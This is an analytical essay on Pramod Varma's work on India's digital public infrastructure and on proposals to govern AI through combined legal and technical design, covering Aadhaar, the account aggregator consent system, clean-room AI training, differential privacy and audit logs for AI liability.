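# Pramod Varma's techno-legal approach to AI governance

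## Who Pramod Varma is and what he says about AI

Pramod Varma is an Indian software architect. He was chief architect of Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that covers about 1.4 billion people, and he designed much of the public software that India has since built around it. Some people who study these systems call India's way of governing them techno-legal, meaning that law and technical design work together so that a system enforces or records what the law requires. For example, if a law requires consent before a bank shares a customer's records, the software can refuse to release them until it receives a digitally signed consent. In 2025 and 2026, Indian technologists and officials proposed governing artificial intelligence in the same way, with Varma's systems as their model. Varma himself has talked mostly about how India can use AI, and only briefly about its dangers.

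Varma grew up in a small town in Kerala and worked for technology start-ups, including one in the United States. He told Abhay Dandekar on the podcast *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, in the episode *Pramod Varma... on digital architecture and creating hope*, that he left commercial work in 2009 to volunteer for the national identity project. Only 17 percent of Indians had a bank account at the time, which Varma attributes to the cost of checking a new customer's identity. The check cost about $25, which made no sense for a bank if the customer was going to deposit $5 or $10. An electronic check costs about 10 cents today, by his figures, and close to 90 percent of Indians have accounts.

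The systems that followed Aadhaar were built to reduce other costs of the same kind. eSign lets people sign documents electronically, and DigiLocker is a digital wallet for certificates and licences. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. In *Public Sector Future* (2023), Microsoft's podcast for public servants, Varma said that Aadhaar made transactions "presence-less", eSign and DigiLocker made them paperless, and UPI made them cashless. DigiLocker has 250 million users, according to *Pramod Varma*, a biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The news agency ANI reported in *Digital India 2.0* (2026) that UPI handles about 242 billion transactions a year.

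Varma's later work tries to extend this approach to other sectors and countries. He has been chief technology officer of the EkStep Foundation, which builds education software, and he co-founded the Foundation for Interoperability in Digital Economy (FIDE), which developed the Beckn protocol in 2018. Srinivasan and Bhoi's *Beckn Protocol* describes it as an open set of rules that lets buyers and sellers on different apps find each other, place and fulfil orders, and handle what follows, without going through a single platform. Since March 2023 Varma has also co-chaired the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure, which advises governments for free with funding from philanthropies.

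Varma is co-founder and chief architect of Networks for Humanity, which the Linux Foundation's *featured speakers* page describes as an international network of labs building infrastructure for an "AI driven digital economy". It works mainly on tokenisation, which means representing an asset as a digital record that software can transfer. One of its projects is the Finternet, a plan for linked financial systems that Carstens and Nilekani set out in *Finternet*, where they acknowledge Varma's help. The paper's abstract includes the aim of embedding "varied governance norms" in the technology, so his work on finance also involves building rules into systems. Varma also advises AI projects in Africa, Latin America and Asia, according to his speaker biography for the Agentic AI Confluence, a 2026 event.

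### Digital public infrastructure and the techno-legal approach

Systems like these are called digital public infrastructure, or DPI. They are shared and interoperable, and governments and companies build services on them. With UPI, for example, a customer at a fruit stall opens a payment app and scans the seller's QR code, and money moves from the customer's bank account to the seller's. Google, WhatsApp and Walmart-owned PhonePe each built an app that can do this, but none of them owns the underlying system. The not-for-profit National Payments Corporation of India developed the common protocols and runs the payment backbone. The customer and seller therefore don't need the same app, and a new company can enter the market without first persuading every bank to deal with it.

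*The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Varma, Matthan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example and contrasts DPI with the older habit of paying a vendor to build one complete system for each government task. In the Microsoft podcast, Varma argued for DPI partly because the future is hard to predict. He said that a government that commissions a full solution assumes it knows what will work in two years, when even AI experts had failed to predict ChatGPT. He would rather build the parts that any solution will need and let companies and civil society do the rest.

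The term DPI is widely used, and the G20 group of large economies agreed on a description of it in 2023, under India's presidency. But Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute defines it or specifies which safeguards a system must have to count as DPI.

The term "techno-legal" has a separate history. An early account comes from Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. *Data Protection Regulation in the Global South* (Bhatt and Burman, 2024) summarises discussions about personal data crossing borders at the institution's 2023 Global Technology Summit, and credits the phrase to "some experts", who are unnamed. Developing countries have different privacy laws, companies find it expensive to comply with all of them, and the regulators are short of staff and money. The experts proposed writing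 the rules into the shared system, so that any service built on it would already follow them.

Bhatt and Burman report the claim that this frees regulation from having to catch up with technology, but they also report a difficulty that I think undercuts the claim.

When the law changes, someone has to change the code too, which may be slow and hard in a system that a whole country uses. Countries would also have to agree on the values behind the rules before anyone could encode them.

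Varma and his co-authors presented a version of their DPI paper at the same summit. The paper covers identity, payment and credential systems, not AI, and it doesn't use the term "techno-legal", though it contains much of the idea. Varma and his colleagues write that designers can build a system to process personal data only with the person's consent, for a stated purpose and for a limited time. Outside experts can check this by inspecting the code, which is open. Varma and his colleagues pair these technical measures with legal ones, such as contracts that bind the companies running a system and amendments to national law where needed.

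Others have applied the phrase "techno-legal" to AI. The volunteer technology foundation iSPIRT defends the idea in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, which answers doubts that the lawyer Rahul Matthan published in January 2025. Matthan is one of Varma's co-authors on the DPI paper, so people within this small circle disagree about whether the method carries over to AI. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, has also applied the phrase to AI, as Free Press Journal reported in *India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance*. Varma does not use the phrase in any of the talks and interviews discussed here, and the arguments that iSPIRT, Matthan and the government make about AI are their own.

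### The 2026 keynote

Varma made his fullest case for India's prospects in AI on 20 February 2026, in a short keynote at the India AI Impact Summit. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), he began his argument by complaining that the debate in India focused too much on whether the country should build its own large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. "LLM is only one part of it," he said. He thought India's real advantage was what it had built over the previous decade.

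Part of that advantage is data. India's sales tax system produces billions of machine-readable invoices that are cryptographically protected against forgery. Varma called them "a goldmine". Electronic road-toll tags leave a similar record of goods in transit. An AI system using these records has less need to guess whether a sale or delivery took place.

He calls the other part programmability. Every major DPI component has an API, an interface that lets one program use another. A lender's software can use these APIs to confirm a borrower's identity, check a document, collect a signature and set up monthly repayments. Presumably an AI system could do the same, though Varma did not describe one that does.

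He then turned to the law, saying that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is "giving us the right to control our own data", and he described individuals and small businesses as the owners of their records. In the keynote, he treated this control as a reason to expect growth, since people who control their data can use it to get services. He did not present the law as a limit on what AI developers may do.

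The talk is best known for its forecast.

 

Varma said that in ten years, countries that have combined AI with DPI "would have done 10x or 50x better" economically than countries with no such infrastructure. He called this "a bold prediction" and gave no data, model or earlier comparison between countries to support it, nor did he say what he would measure. If he meant the size of two economies that start out equal, one would have to outgrow the other by about 26 percent a year to be ten times larger after ten years, and by about 48 percent a year to be fifty times larger. If he meant growth rates, one country would have to grow at 10 or 50 percent a year while the other grew at 1 percent. Even the lower figure is extreme on either reading, so the forecast is better read as enthusiasm than as an estimate.

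A count of start-ups is the closest thing to evidence in the speech. Varma said India had 1,000 in 2016 and has 100,000 today, and he cited a prediction of a million by 2035. DPI probably helped some of these companies, but cheap smartphones and investors' money arrived in the same years, and the count alone is not enough to separate their effects or to show anything about AI.

The keynote is in some tension with what Varma had said about privacy three years earlier. In the Microsoft podcast he recalled the fear that the state would use Aadhaar for surveillance, or would find new uses for the data once it had them. He credited the system's survival in court to "data minimalism, and very well-contained purpose", and he warned that "the more data you accumulate, the more questions come". By 2026 he was praising the data trail that more than a billion people leave behind. The two positions are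 compatible, because Aadhaar can hold very little while the tax and payment systems hold a lot. But a right to control collected data protects people only if they can exercise it and someone enforces it, whereas data that nobody collected cannot leak or be reused.

After Varma finished, the moderator asked the panel that followed how DPI could reduce the new risks that come with AI. According to the summary in dig.watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026), another speaker, Hans Wijayasuriya, named safeguards among the priorities for governments.

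### Uses, concerns and omissions

Varma's preference for using AI over building it goes back at least to 2024. He said in AIM's *India's UPI Moment in AI Will Be Driven by Usage, Not Production* that India's equivalent of the UPI boom would come "through the usage of AI, more than the production of AI". He was unsure whether India would produce another OpenAI. He expected very large models to exist alongside small specialised ones, such as a model that knows Indian law and drafts contracts in Indian languages. He also described AI already in use in the tax system, where it processed invoices and spotted fraud, including circular chains of transactions.

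Varma is most excited about voice. He told AIM that UPI "will go through the roof" if people can pay by speaking. According to the announcement of SYNAPSE's talk *How India is betting big on AI to reinvent its economy* (2025), his reason is that voice could bring 500 million more Indians into the transaction economy, in a country with thousands of languages where people type little.

On *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, Dandekar asked Varma about safeguards for AI. Varma said of progress in AI, space travel and gene editing, "You can't stop it." His first worry was that a few people might hold the wealth and knowledge and make the decisions while everyone else becomes second class. He also asked whether communities and nations, from Indian states to Ethiopia and Peru, would keep reasonable control of their own future or merely consume what others produce. And he wanted hundreds of companies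 to coexist, because he believes diversity makes India resilient and does the same for technology.

These concerns are about who holds power over AI. DPI is clearly relevant to them because UPI was built to stop any one company from owning payments.

Yet when Dandekar asked about the companies that have amassed that power, Varma relied on the market. OpenAI and its rivals need customers, he said, and "if the world is their customer, they can't screw their own customer". This is hard to reconcile with his case for DPI. In the Microsoft podcast, he had said that any company wants to lock in its customers, and that governments therefore cannot leave interoperability to the market. Customers who cannot easily leave have little power to punish a supplier, and people harmed by someone else's use of an AI product may never have been customers.

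Varma is more cautious about what infrastructure can do by itself. He told Dandekar that it is a "necessary condition and not sufficiency", and compared it to a highway in a place where few people own cars or know how to drive. A country can open bank accounts for everyone and find that hardly anyone uses them. His remedies were awareness campaigns and practical explanations, such as showing a shopkeeper how she could borrow more cheaply than from a local moneylender. He made this point about adoption and did not extend it to safeguards. He described a general method for handling risk: move in small yearly steps, ask people outside technology what might go wrong, and work their answers into the design.

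In the keynote, the two podcasts and the AIM interview, Varma does not discuss many of the risks that dominate debates about AI governance. He leaves out deepfakes, AI agents that take harmful actions, mistakes by AI systems in public services, and who should pay for the damage. He recommends voice payments without mentioning that fraudsters can clone voices. He mentions loss of human control only as a joke, telling Dandekar that at the old pace India would still be opening bank accounts after the robots had taken over.

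In the 2024 paper, Varma and colleagues do advise governments to have independent experts audit the code and the running system. That suits a payment system, because its source code shows which data it collects and where it sends them. An AI model's code reveals much less, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical values set during training, and the paper offers no method for inspecting those values.

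## How consent and data limits were built into Aadhaar and data sharing

### What Aadhaar stores and what it gives out

People enrolling in Aadhaar give four facts: their name, gender, address and date of birth. The many who don't know their date of birth can give just an age. Varma told Microsoft that Aadhaar was probably the only identity system in the world with so few. The database has no fields for income, occupation or religion, so it can't leak them, although an Indian surname often reveals caste and religion.

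Varma's count leaves out the biometrics. People who enrol also give ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a photograph of the face. Aadhaar needs these to stop anyone from enrolling twice, and they let people prove who they are without a document. A leak would be especially harmful because people can't replace a fingerprint as they can a password. The biometrics are also stored in one place. Rahul Matthan, who generally defends the design, told Iyer (2023), in *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, that Aadhaar's core database is the only centralised store of data in India's DPI.

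Another safeguard limits what comes out of that store. A bank or ration shop sends in an Aadhaar number with a name or a fingerprint, and the system returns yes or no. Matthan argues that anyone searching a database for one person will come across others, and that a yes-or-no matching service avoids this because it can't be searched.

This restricts only outsiders who use the matching service. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, has to compare each new applicant's biometrics with everyone else's to catch duplicates. A separate service called e-KYC, for "know your customer", sends approved companies a customer's details instead of a yes or no. Each query can also leave a record of who asked and when, and years of such records would show a good deal about someone's dealings with banks, phone companies and welfare offices.

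UIDAI added two more protections in January 2018, in a circular titled *Enhancing Privacy of Aadhaar holders*. One is the Virtual ID, a random 16-digit number that a person can give out in place of the Aadhaar number. People can generate as many as they like, and each new one cancels the last, as The Week's *Aadhaar reform* explained. If a shop copies down a Virtual ID, that number stops working once the holder generates another. But this helps only people who know about Virtual IDs and use them.

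The other protection is the UID token. As the Department of Telecommunications described, UIDAI gives a phone company a code specific to that company so it can recognise a returning customer. If a bank and a phone company hold different tokens for the same woman, they can't link their records by comparing the tokens, but they can still link them by her name, address or phone number.

The circular, as reproduced by OpenGov Asia (2018), let agencies that were legally required to use the Aadhaar number keep storing it, and only the others had to switch to tokens. By then UIDAI had issued more than 1.19 billion numbers over seven years, and many organisations already held copies that the redesign could not recall. Sunil Abraham, who then ran the Centre for Internet & Society, a research group, warned that some databases of Aadhaar numbers would "still float around" unless UIDAI revoked the numbers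 completely.

### A shopkeeper's loan

DEPA is meant for records that people want to share. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the design in 2020 as *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture*. The paper's acknowledgements credit iSPIRT's team with preparing it and don't mention Varma, though he told Microsoft that "we" built the data layer along with those for identity, signatures and payments.

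NITI Aayog gives the example of a woman who owns a small neighbourhood shop. Banks usually lend against property, and 92 percent of India's small businesses lacked formal credit even before the pandemic. Suppose she owns no property but has months of customer payments in her bank account. To show those payments to a new lender, she would once have had to bring notarised printouts or hand over her bank password so that the lender's software could copy her account pages.

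With DEPA, the lender sends a request to an account aggregator, a company that the central bank licenses to carry financial data and bars from almost any other business. The aggregator tells the borrower what the lender wants, for what purpose and until when. If she agrees, it creates a consent artefact and presents it to her bank. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and usage fit, and that the aggregator is genuine. Then it digitally signs the records and sends them through the aggregator to the lender. Encryption keeps the aggregator from reading the records, and the Reserve Bank of India (2025) forbids it to keep them.

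Sahamati, the network's industry body, publishes a sample artefact for a loan application, Sahamati's *Consent Artefact*, with these fields:

| Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|
| Start and expiry of the consent | 6 December to 26 December 2019 |
| Mode | Store |
| Type of fetch | One time |
| Kinds of data | Profile, summary and transactions |
| Parties | Identifiers for the lender, the bank and the customer |
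| Purpose | Code 103, to process a loan application |
| Period that the records cover | 1 June to 1 December 2019 |
| Data life | 15 days |
| Frequency | Once a day |
| Signature | A digital signature on the consent details |

The Reserve Bank also requires the consent artefact to include an address that receives a notice each time someone uses the artefact. The compulsory details include an expiry date for the consent but no limit on how long the lender may keep the data.

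Software can enforce much of this. Once the consent expires, the artefact fails the bank's check and the bank stops sending records. If the shopkeeper withdraws all or part of her consent, the aggregator sends the bank a new artefact, which the bank has to follow. The bank logs every request, and the shopkeeper can look up which consents she gave and who received her data.

None of that applies to the copy the lender already has. The 15-day data life is an instruction that the lender's own staff or software must carry out. Withdrawing consent stops the next transfer but does not delete the data already sent. The network also cannot detect whether the lender uses her statements beyond the stated purpose, for example to decide which insurance to sell her. The Reserve Bank forbids lenders to use or disclose the data beyond what the artefact allows, but someone has to detect and punish breaches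 of this legal duty. NITI Aayog acknowledged in 2020 that a right to deletion depended on a legal framework that recognised it, and that consent could not be the only safeguard.

Under another version of Sahamati's *Consent Artefact*, a single approval lets a lender monitor an existing loan for two years, fetching new records without asking the borrower again. This gives the lender early warning of trouble. The borrower can revoke the consent but may not feel free to do so while owing the lender money.

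She may not feel free to refuse the first request either, but Sahamati has a more promising remedy for this. Its *Fair Use Explained Series Webinar Presentation on Process based B2B Templates* (2026) sets out a fixed purpose code for each type of use and upper limits on everything else a lender can request. Aggregators are supposed to detect and block requests that exceed the limits, and banks may check again if they wish. A shopkeeper who needs a loan quickly is unlikely to question a request for too many months of transactions, but software can reject it every time. However, Sahamati, which market participants set up, decides how strict the limits are.

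The way aggregators earn money is a further problem. NITI Aayog wanted companies whose incentives were close to the customer's. Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026) reports that under a common pricing model that began on 1 December 2026, lenders and other recipients pay the fees, customers pay nothing directly, and the charges depend on successful data fetches. An aggregator therefore earns nothing by persuading a customer not to share her data.

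The network has processed 620 million consents and more than 7 billion data shares, or about 11 shares for each consent, Business Standard reported. At the end of October it had 16 aggregators, 177 institutions supplying data and 1,212 receiving it. The Department of Financial Services had counted 179 suppliers and 989 recipients in March, so of these two groups, only the recipients had grown in number.

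Loans that used the Account Aggregator network came to 3.82 trillion rupees in the year to March 2026, or 8.4 percent of retail and small-business lending by value, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). First-time borrowers took 18.2 percent of the loans at the institutions Sahamati analysed. These are counts of loans that passed through the network, and some of the borrowers would surely have got credit without it.

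### Law after technology

A techno-legal system is supposed to combine technical design with law, but Aadhaar ran for more than five years without a specific statute binding UIDAI to its own design. UIDAI issued the first number in September 2010, and Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016. By then, enrolment was well over 600 million, a figure it had passed in under four years, according to Computer History Museum's *Digitizing India* (2024), an account of a talk by Varma.

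Opponents challenged Aadhaar in the Supreme Court in 2012, and the court ruled in September 2018. Varma's view is that Aadhaar survived because it collected minimal data and had a well-contained purpose, but the judgment only partly supports this. The Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act* records that the judges upheld the Act by four to one but struck down individual sections.

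After the Supreme Court of India's ruling in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the government could still require Aadhaar for subsidies and welfare benefits. For people who want these benefits, enrolment "assumes the character of compulsory enrolment", according to the headnote. Taxpayers still had to link Aadhaar to their tax numbers. They no longer had to link it to bank accounts or mobile phones, as The Hindu's *Highlights of the Aadhaar verdict* reported.

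The court struck down section 57, which had let the state and "any body corporate or person" use Aadhaar to check identity. It also removed a senior official's power to order disclosure on national security grounds, and cut the time UIDAI could keep authentication records from five years to six months. People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* sets out these changes. The majority thought individuals should also be able to file complaints about offences under the Act, which only UIDAI could do until then, and it barred the storage of transaction metadata, according to The Wire's *Supreme Court Upholds Validity of Aadhaar*.

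The law opened Aadhaar to any company or person, so it is hard to call its purpose well contained, and the judges imposed many of the limits themselves. Keeping authentication records for five years fits poorly with data minimalism. Justice Sikri, writing for the majority, also gave a reason that has little to do with design: "Dignity to the marginalised outweighs privacy." Justice Chandrachud dissented. He would have struck down compulsory Aadhaar for subsidies, and he said the government had committed a fraud on the Constitution by passing the Act as a money bill. In 2019, Parliament restored some of the private use the court had barred, when it let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar for customers who choose it.

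India had no general data protection law until the DPDP Act of 2023. Section 6 of the Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unconditional, and to cover only the data needed for the stated purpose. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. DEPA's software could not oblige a company to erase data after consent was withdrawn, but the Act does, unless another law requires the company to keep the data.

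The duty is not yet in force, though. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board took effect at once, registration of consent managers followed a year later, and the main obligations on companies start only in May 2027. Until then, the shopkeeper has to rely on the Reserve Bank's rules if her lender keeps her statements too long.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act is weakest in protecting people from misuse of their data by the state, which was the fear about Aadhaar from the start. Section 17 allows the central government to exempt any public body it names, for reasons that include national security and public order, and frees the state from the general duty to erase data. Section 7 lets public bodies use data they already hold to provide subsidies and benefits without asking for consent again.

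The Act also doesn't require every system to be independently checked before it starts running. Rajkotwala and Jadhav, who argue that India needs a statutory definition of DPI, point out that the Act requires impact assessments and independent audits only from organisations that the government has named as "significant". Running a system used by millions doesn't automatically put an organisation in that category. Their example is Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to check in air passengers, and which no statute required to be independently assessed before launch. The government maintained that the data stayed on travellers' phones and was shared only with airports, but technical reporting in 2024 alleged that the app was also sending data to cloud servers associated with its vendor.

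The case for checks before launch is strong, and it applies directly to the techno-legal approach, because a safeguard in a design document protects nobody if the running system works differently. It is less clear whether India needs a single definition of DPI to get those checks. The Reserve Bank licenses account aggregators and requires an outside audit of their systems at least every two years, even though they have no DPI statute.

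### When the fingerprint reader says no

Limits on data do not help people whom the system fails to recognise, a criticism of Aadhaar that Usha Ramanathan, an Indian lawyer and researcher, has made for years. In an interview for the AI Now Institute before the 2026 summit, she said that she and others had correctly predicted trouble for old people, manual workers and people who handle chemicals. She blames a child's death on the family's failure to link Aadhaar to their food rations. She also objects that private companies gained access to the system. She said there is "no feedback loop", because nobody running Aadhaar had to find out whether it worked, and people had to make the ID work for them.

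The best evidence on exclusion comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial in the subsidised food programme. The programme loses grain to "leakage", which is food the government issues but households never receive. In the trial, which covered about 15 million beneficiaries, randomly chosen sub-districts began requiring biometric authentication at ration shops before others did.

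*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) found that authentication by itself did not reduce leakage and slightly raised the cost of collecting rations for the average household. Households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost 10 percent of their benefits.

The state then began using the transaction records to decide how much grain each shop should get. Leakage fell a lot, but so did the food that genuine households received. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi objected to how the economists had publicised this, arguing that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that leakage had fallen after authentication came in, when there was none. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar defended their methods in a reply under the same title. The critics seem right on this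 narrow point, because the fall in leakage came with the later reform and the random assignment tested only the authentication requirement. The evidence of losses among households without a linked number does come from the randomised comparison.

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018, saying they belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reported that the economists surveyed a sample of the cancelled cards and found that close to 88 percent had belonged to real households.

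Varma does not answer Ramanathan directly in the talks and interviews covered here, but he does explain why he thinks the system includes people. He told Microsoft that enrolment relied on trained local partners who spoke the language and had the villagers' trust. The partners earned 40 rupees for each Aadhaar number generated. In the Computer History Museum talk, he described a printed QR code that works offline and small fingerprint machines that brought banking to villages without a branch.

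These measures probably brought many people in. Assistance and paper help those who have no smartphone or cannot read. But the fingerprint machine does not address Ramanathan's concerns well, because worn fingerprints are one of the problems she describes, and a printed code is useful only if the ration shop accepts it. Matthan replied more directly to Iyer, saying that many early exclusions occurred because people had not yet obtained or linked their Aadhaar numbers, and that when biometrics fail, people should be able to authenticate another way, such as with a code sent to a phone.

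Muralidharan and his colleagues also recommend offline fallbacks, and they advise governments to put improving beneficiaries' experience ahead of budget savings. But fallbacks offer little protection if officials may refuse them. In 2025, in a case about people with disabilities, the Supreme Court made some fallbacks a legal requirement for digital identity checks. Its 20 directions, described in The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine*, require institutions to allow paper and offline options and to accept thumb impressions. They also relax the "liveness" tests, such as blinking at a camera, that some people physically cannot pass.

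## How the approach would work for AI training, use and liability

Volunteers at iSPIRT wrote the designs that extend DEPA to AI. Varma's known role was in the original system. IIIT Bangalore, the university that hosts his Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure, describes him as DEPA's chief architect. He did not co-write the book chapter in which Sundaram, Vaswani and three colleagues proposed DEPA for machine learning, and he did not sign iSPIRT's posts on the subject. The IT ministry launched a handbook on the training design in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026, and he is not among the speakers named in Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026).

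No software controls what the shopkeeper's lender does with its copy of her bank statements, and the designs start from this weakness. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* acknowledges that "today there are no technical means to ensure that consent is respected." The main remedy is the confidential clean room, a secure computing environment that lets a program work on data without showing the data to anyone. Microsoft (2022) had already presented clean rooms in research slides as the next stage of DEPA.

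### DEPA Training

iSPIRT gives the example of three drug companies that are working on the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model of who responds to treatment. The companies don't want to show each other their data, and the patients agreed to share theirs only with the company that ran their own trial.

Under DEPA Training, the companies first sign an electronic contract that software can read and enforce. It states who may use which data, for what purpose and with what privacy limits. Each company then encrypts its data and uploads them to the clean room. The clean room uses confidential computing, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as keeping data encrypted even while a program is using them. Before the clean room can decrypt anything, its processor must produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof that the hardware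 is genuine and is running the agreed program. The program combines the datasets and trains the model. Only the model and the logs leave the clean room, and only the party named in the contract can decrypt the model.

Encrypted copies of the companies' data travel to the clean room, which in iSPIRT's own demonstration runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* says that "data never changes hands", which is true only in the sense that nobody else can read the data. The companies also have to trust the chip maker and whoever checked the program.

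Hiding the records is not enough, because the finished model can reveal them. Pillutla, in *Towards user-level differential privacy at scale*, points to experiments in which models leaked parts of their training data. DEPA Training therefore adds random noise during training, using a method called differential privacy. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results,

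Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so someone studying the model learns almost the same thing whether or not a given patient's record was used. Many systems add a second number, δ, which allows a small departure from this limit.

Each release from the same data reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. The total allowed is the privacy budget. Suppose the companies set a budget of 1 and each release costs 0.1:

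| Releases so far | Budget spent | Budget left | Largest factor by which one record can change a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.72 |

The clean room would refuse an eleventh release.

The strength of this protection depends on the privacy budget, ε. According to the University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, NIST guidance treats an ε below 1 as generally low risk, but many real systems use values between 1 and 10. At 10, the factor is about 22,000. Experiments suggest that values as high as 3 can still resist attempts to determine whether someone's record was in the data, so the formula gives a worst case. Even so, a promise that training is "differentially private" means little without a published ε.

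A small ε also requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy usually drops most with small datasets, such as a few hundred trial patients. The guarantee covers one unit of data, which may be a single scan. If ε is 1 per scan and a patient has 20 scans in the dataset, the guarantee for that patient can be as weak as an ε of 20.

DEPA Training is at the demonstration stage. *DEPA for Training*, iSPIRT's guide to its published code, describes the software as work in progress and warns against using it in production. It offers demonstrations with Covid-19 records, brain scans and credit data. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported the October launch as a rollout, but the ministry released a draft handbook for discussion, prepared with iSPIRT. Its forecast that the framework could "unlock $500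 billion" in value by 2030 is therefore about a system not yet in general use.

### DEPA Inference

Inference means running a trained model on new data, for example to score one loan applicant. DEPA Inference is iSPIRT's name for the account aggregator network that the shopkeeper used, in which her bank sends no data without a valid consent artefact. The network is already deployed, but it controls only access to the data.

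A newer version, DEPA Private Inferencing, is meant to control use as well. After the customer consents, the company holding her data encrypts it and sends it to a clean room that contains the lender's model. Samyog, a non-profit set up to oversee the system, runs the service that holds the decryption keys. That service releases a key only after the clean room proves that it is running code Samyog approved. The model then returns a result in a format fixed in advance and keeps nothing. A lender could calculate the shopkeeper's credit score this way, but it couldn't keep her statements or search them for ways to sell her insurance.

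iSPIRT has described one production deployment of Private Inferencing, between an unnamed commercial bank and an unnamed financial technology company. The system checks whether a customer of the technology company already has an account at the bank, and returns yes or no. iSPIRT reports that it ran more than 2 million checks in the first two weeks, 99 percent of them in under a tenth of a second. If the figures are right, clean rooms are fast enough for routine banking. The figures show much less about AI, because looking someone up in a customer list doesn't require a model.

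iSPIRT also promotes the system as a way to reduce legal work. Once the main duties of the DPDP Act start, a bank that sees a customer's phone number and tax number will have to manage her consent and delete her data on time. iSPIRT argues that a clean room simplifies this because the bank never sees them. A regulator might disagree, because the bank is still using her data for its own business.

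### AI Chain

AI Chain is only a proposal. It would record each stage of a model's life, from the licensing of its training data to its individual answers. To protect privacy, iSPIRT's volunteers would log facts about each use but leave out the question and the answer. Based on the fields they list, a record for a government welfare assistant might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Sample value |
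|---|---|
| User | Code K7-4410, valid only for this service |
| Model | Welfare assistant, version 3.2 |
| Dataset | State pension rules, August 2026 version |
| Operation | Generate an answer |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Responsible operator | State welfare department |
| Link to previous record | Hash 9c1e... |
| Signature | The operator's digital signature |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a record. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Auditors can detect that mismatch, but they can't detect a record that was false when the operator created it, or a use that nobody logged.

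iSPIRT points out that the web already relies on logs of this type. Chrome and Apple require the certificates that identify secure websites to appear in public logs if they were issued after 2018. But browsers enforce that rule by refusing to trust unlogged certificates. AI has no equivalent checkpoint, because people can run a model on their own computer.

### Can a log decide who is to blame?

The idea of using DEPA to assign blame came from a government report. The IT ministry published it for consultation on 6 January 2025, as Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* describes. Responding in the newspaper Mint on 15 January, Rahul Matthan wrote that the government report proposed giving everyone involved in AI a permanent, unique identity and using the consent artefact to track what they did, so that officials could find out who was responsible when an AI system caused harm.

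Matthan has long supported building rules into technology, and NITI Aayog thanked him in its 2020 paper on DEPA. But in *The Report on AI Regulation* (2025), he wrote that this use of the artefact "makes my skin crawl." He thought it would turn a tool for privacy into a tool for tracking people, and that it wouldn't work because the companies that manage consent cannot establish permanent identities or see the data passing through their systems. They therefore can't tell whether a model misused the data.

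iSPIRT's volunteers replied in September 2025. They said that people were confusing separate systems, and that a new ledger, AI Chain, would do the tracking. This deals with Matthan's practical objection by dropping the consent artefact as the main tool for assigning liability, which suggests that he was right about its limits.

On privacy, they argued that each service could identify a user by a different code, as with Aadhaar's Virtual IDs and tokens, and that the log would hold no content. These are real protections, but a record of when someone used a debt adviser or a clinic's chatbot is revealing even without the conversation, and in 2018 the Supreme Court barred the storage of Aadhaar's transaction metadata. AI Chain would also link people's identifiers to their data and consent artefacts, so privacy would depend heavily on who can search it. iSPIRT says law and oversight must restrict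 access.

One argument for Varma's techno-legal approach is that India lacks the judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people, so systems have to enforce the rules themselves. This is persuasive for rules that software can check, such as a ban on using data after consent expires. It is much weaker for liability, because judges and auditors would still have to examine the evidence that AI Chain would produce. Good records might shorten each case, but they could also lead to more cases.

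Matthan's critics at iSPIRT also had to explain how to write rules for unforeseen failures. They propose starting with a basic system and changing it as failures are discovered, with technology doing about 80 percent of the work. But a log captures only the fields its designers thought to include, and nobody can fix a failure until someone notices it. Bhatt and Burman's warning that code is slow to change applies here too.

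iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* argues that regulators should deal with changing technology by requiring a result and leaving the method open. A rule could require privacy in AI training and let developers choose differential privacy or another technique. Regulators would then need measurements and regular audits to check whether the method works. This is sensible, but it gives up part of what made the earlier systems effective. Every bank in the account aggregator network has to check the same consent artefact, whereas companies that choose their own methods need separate inspections.

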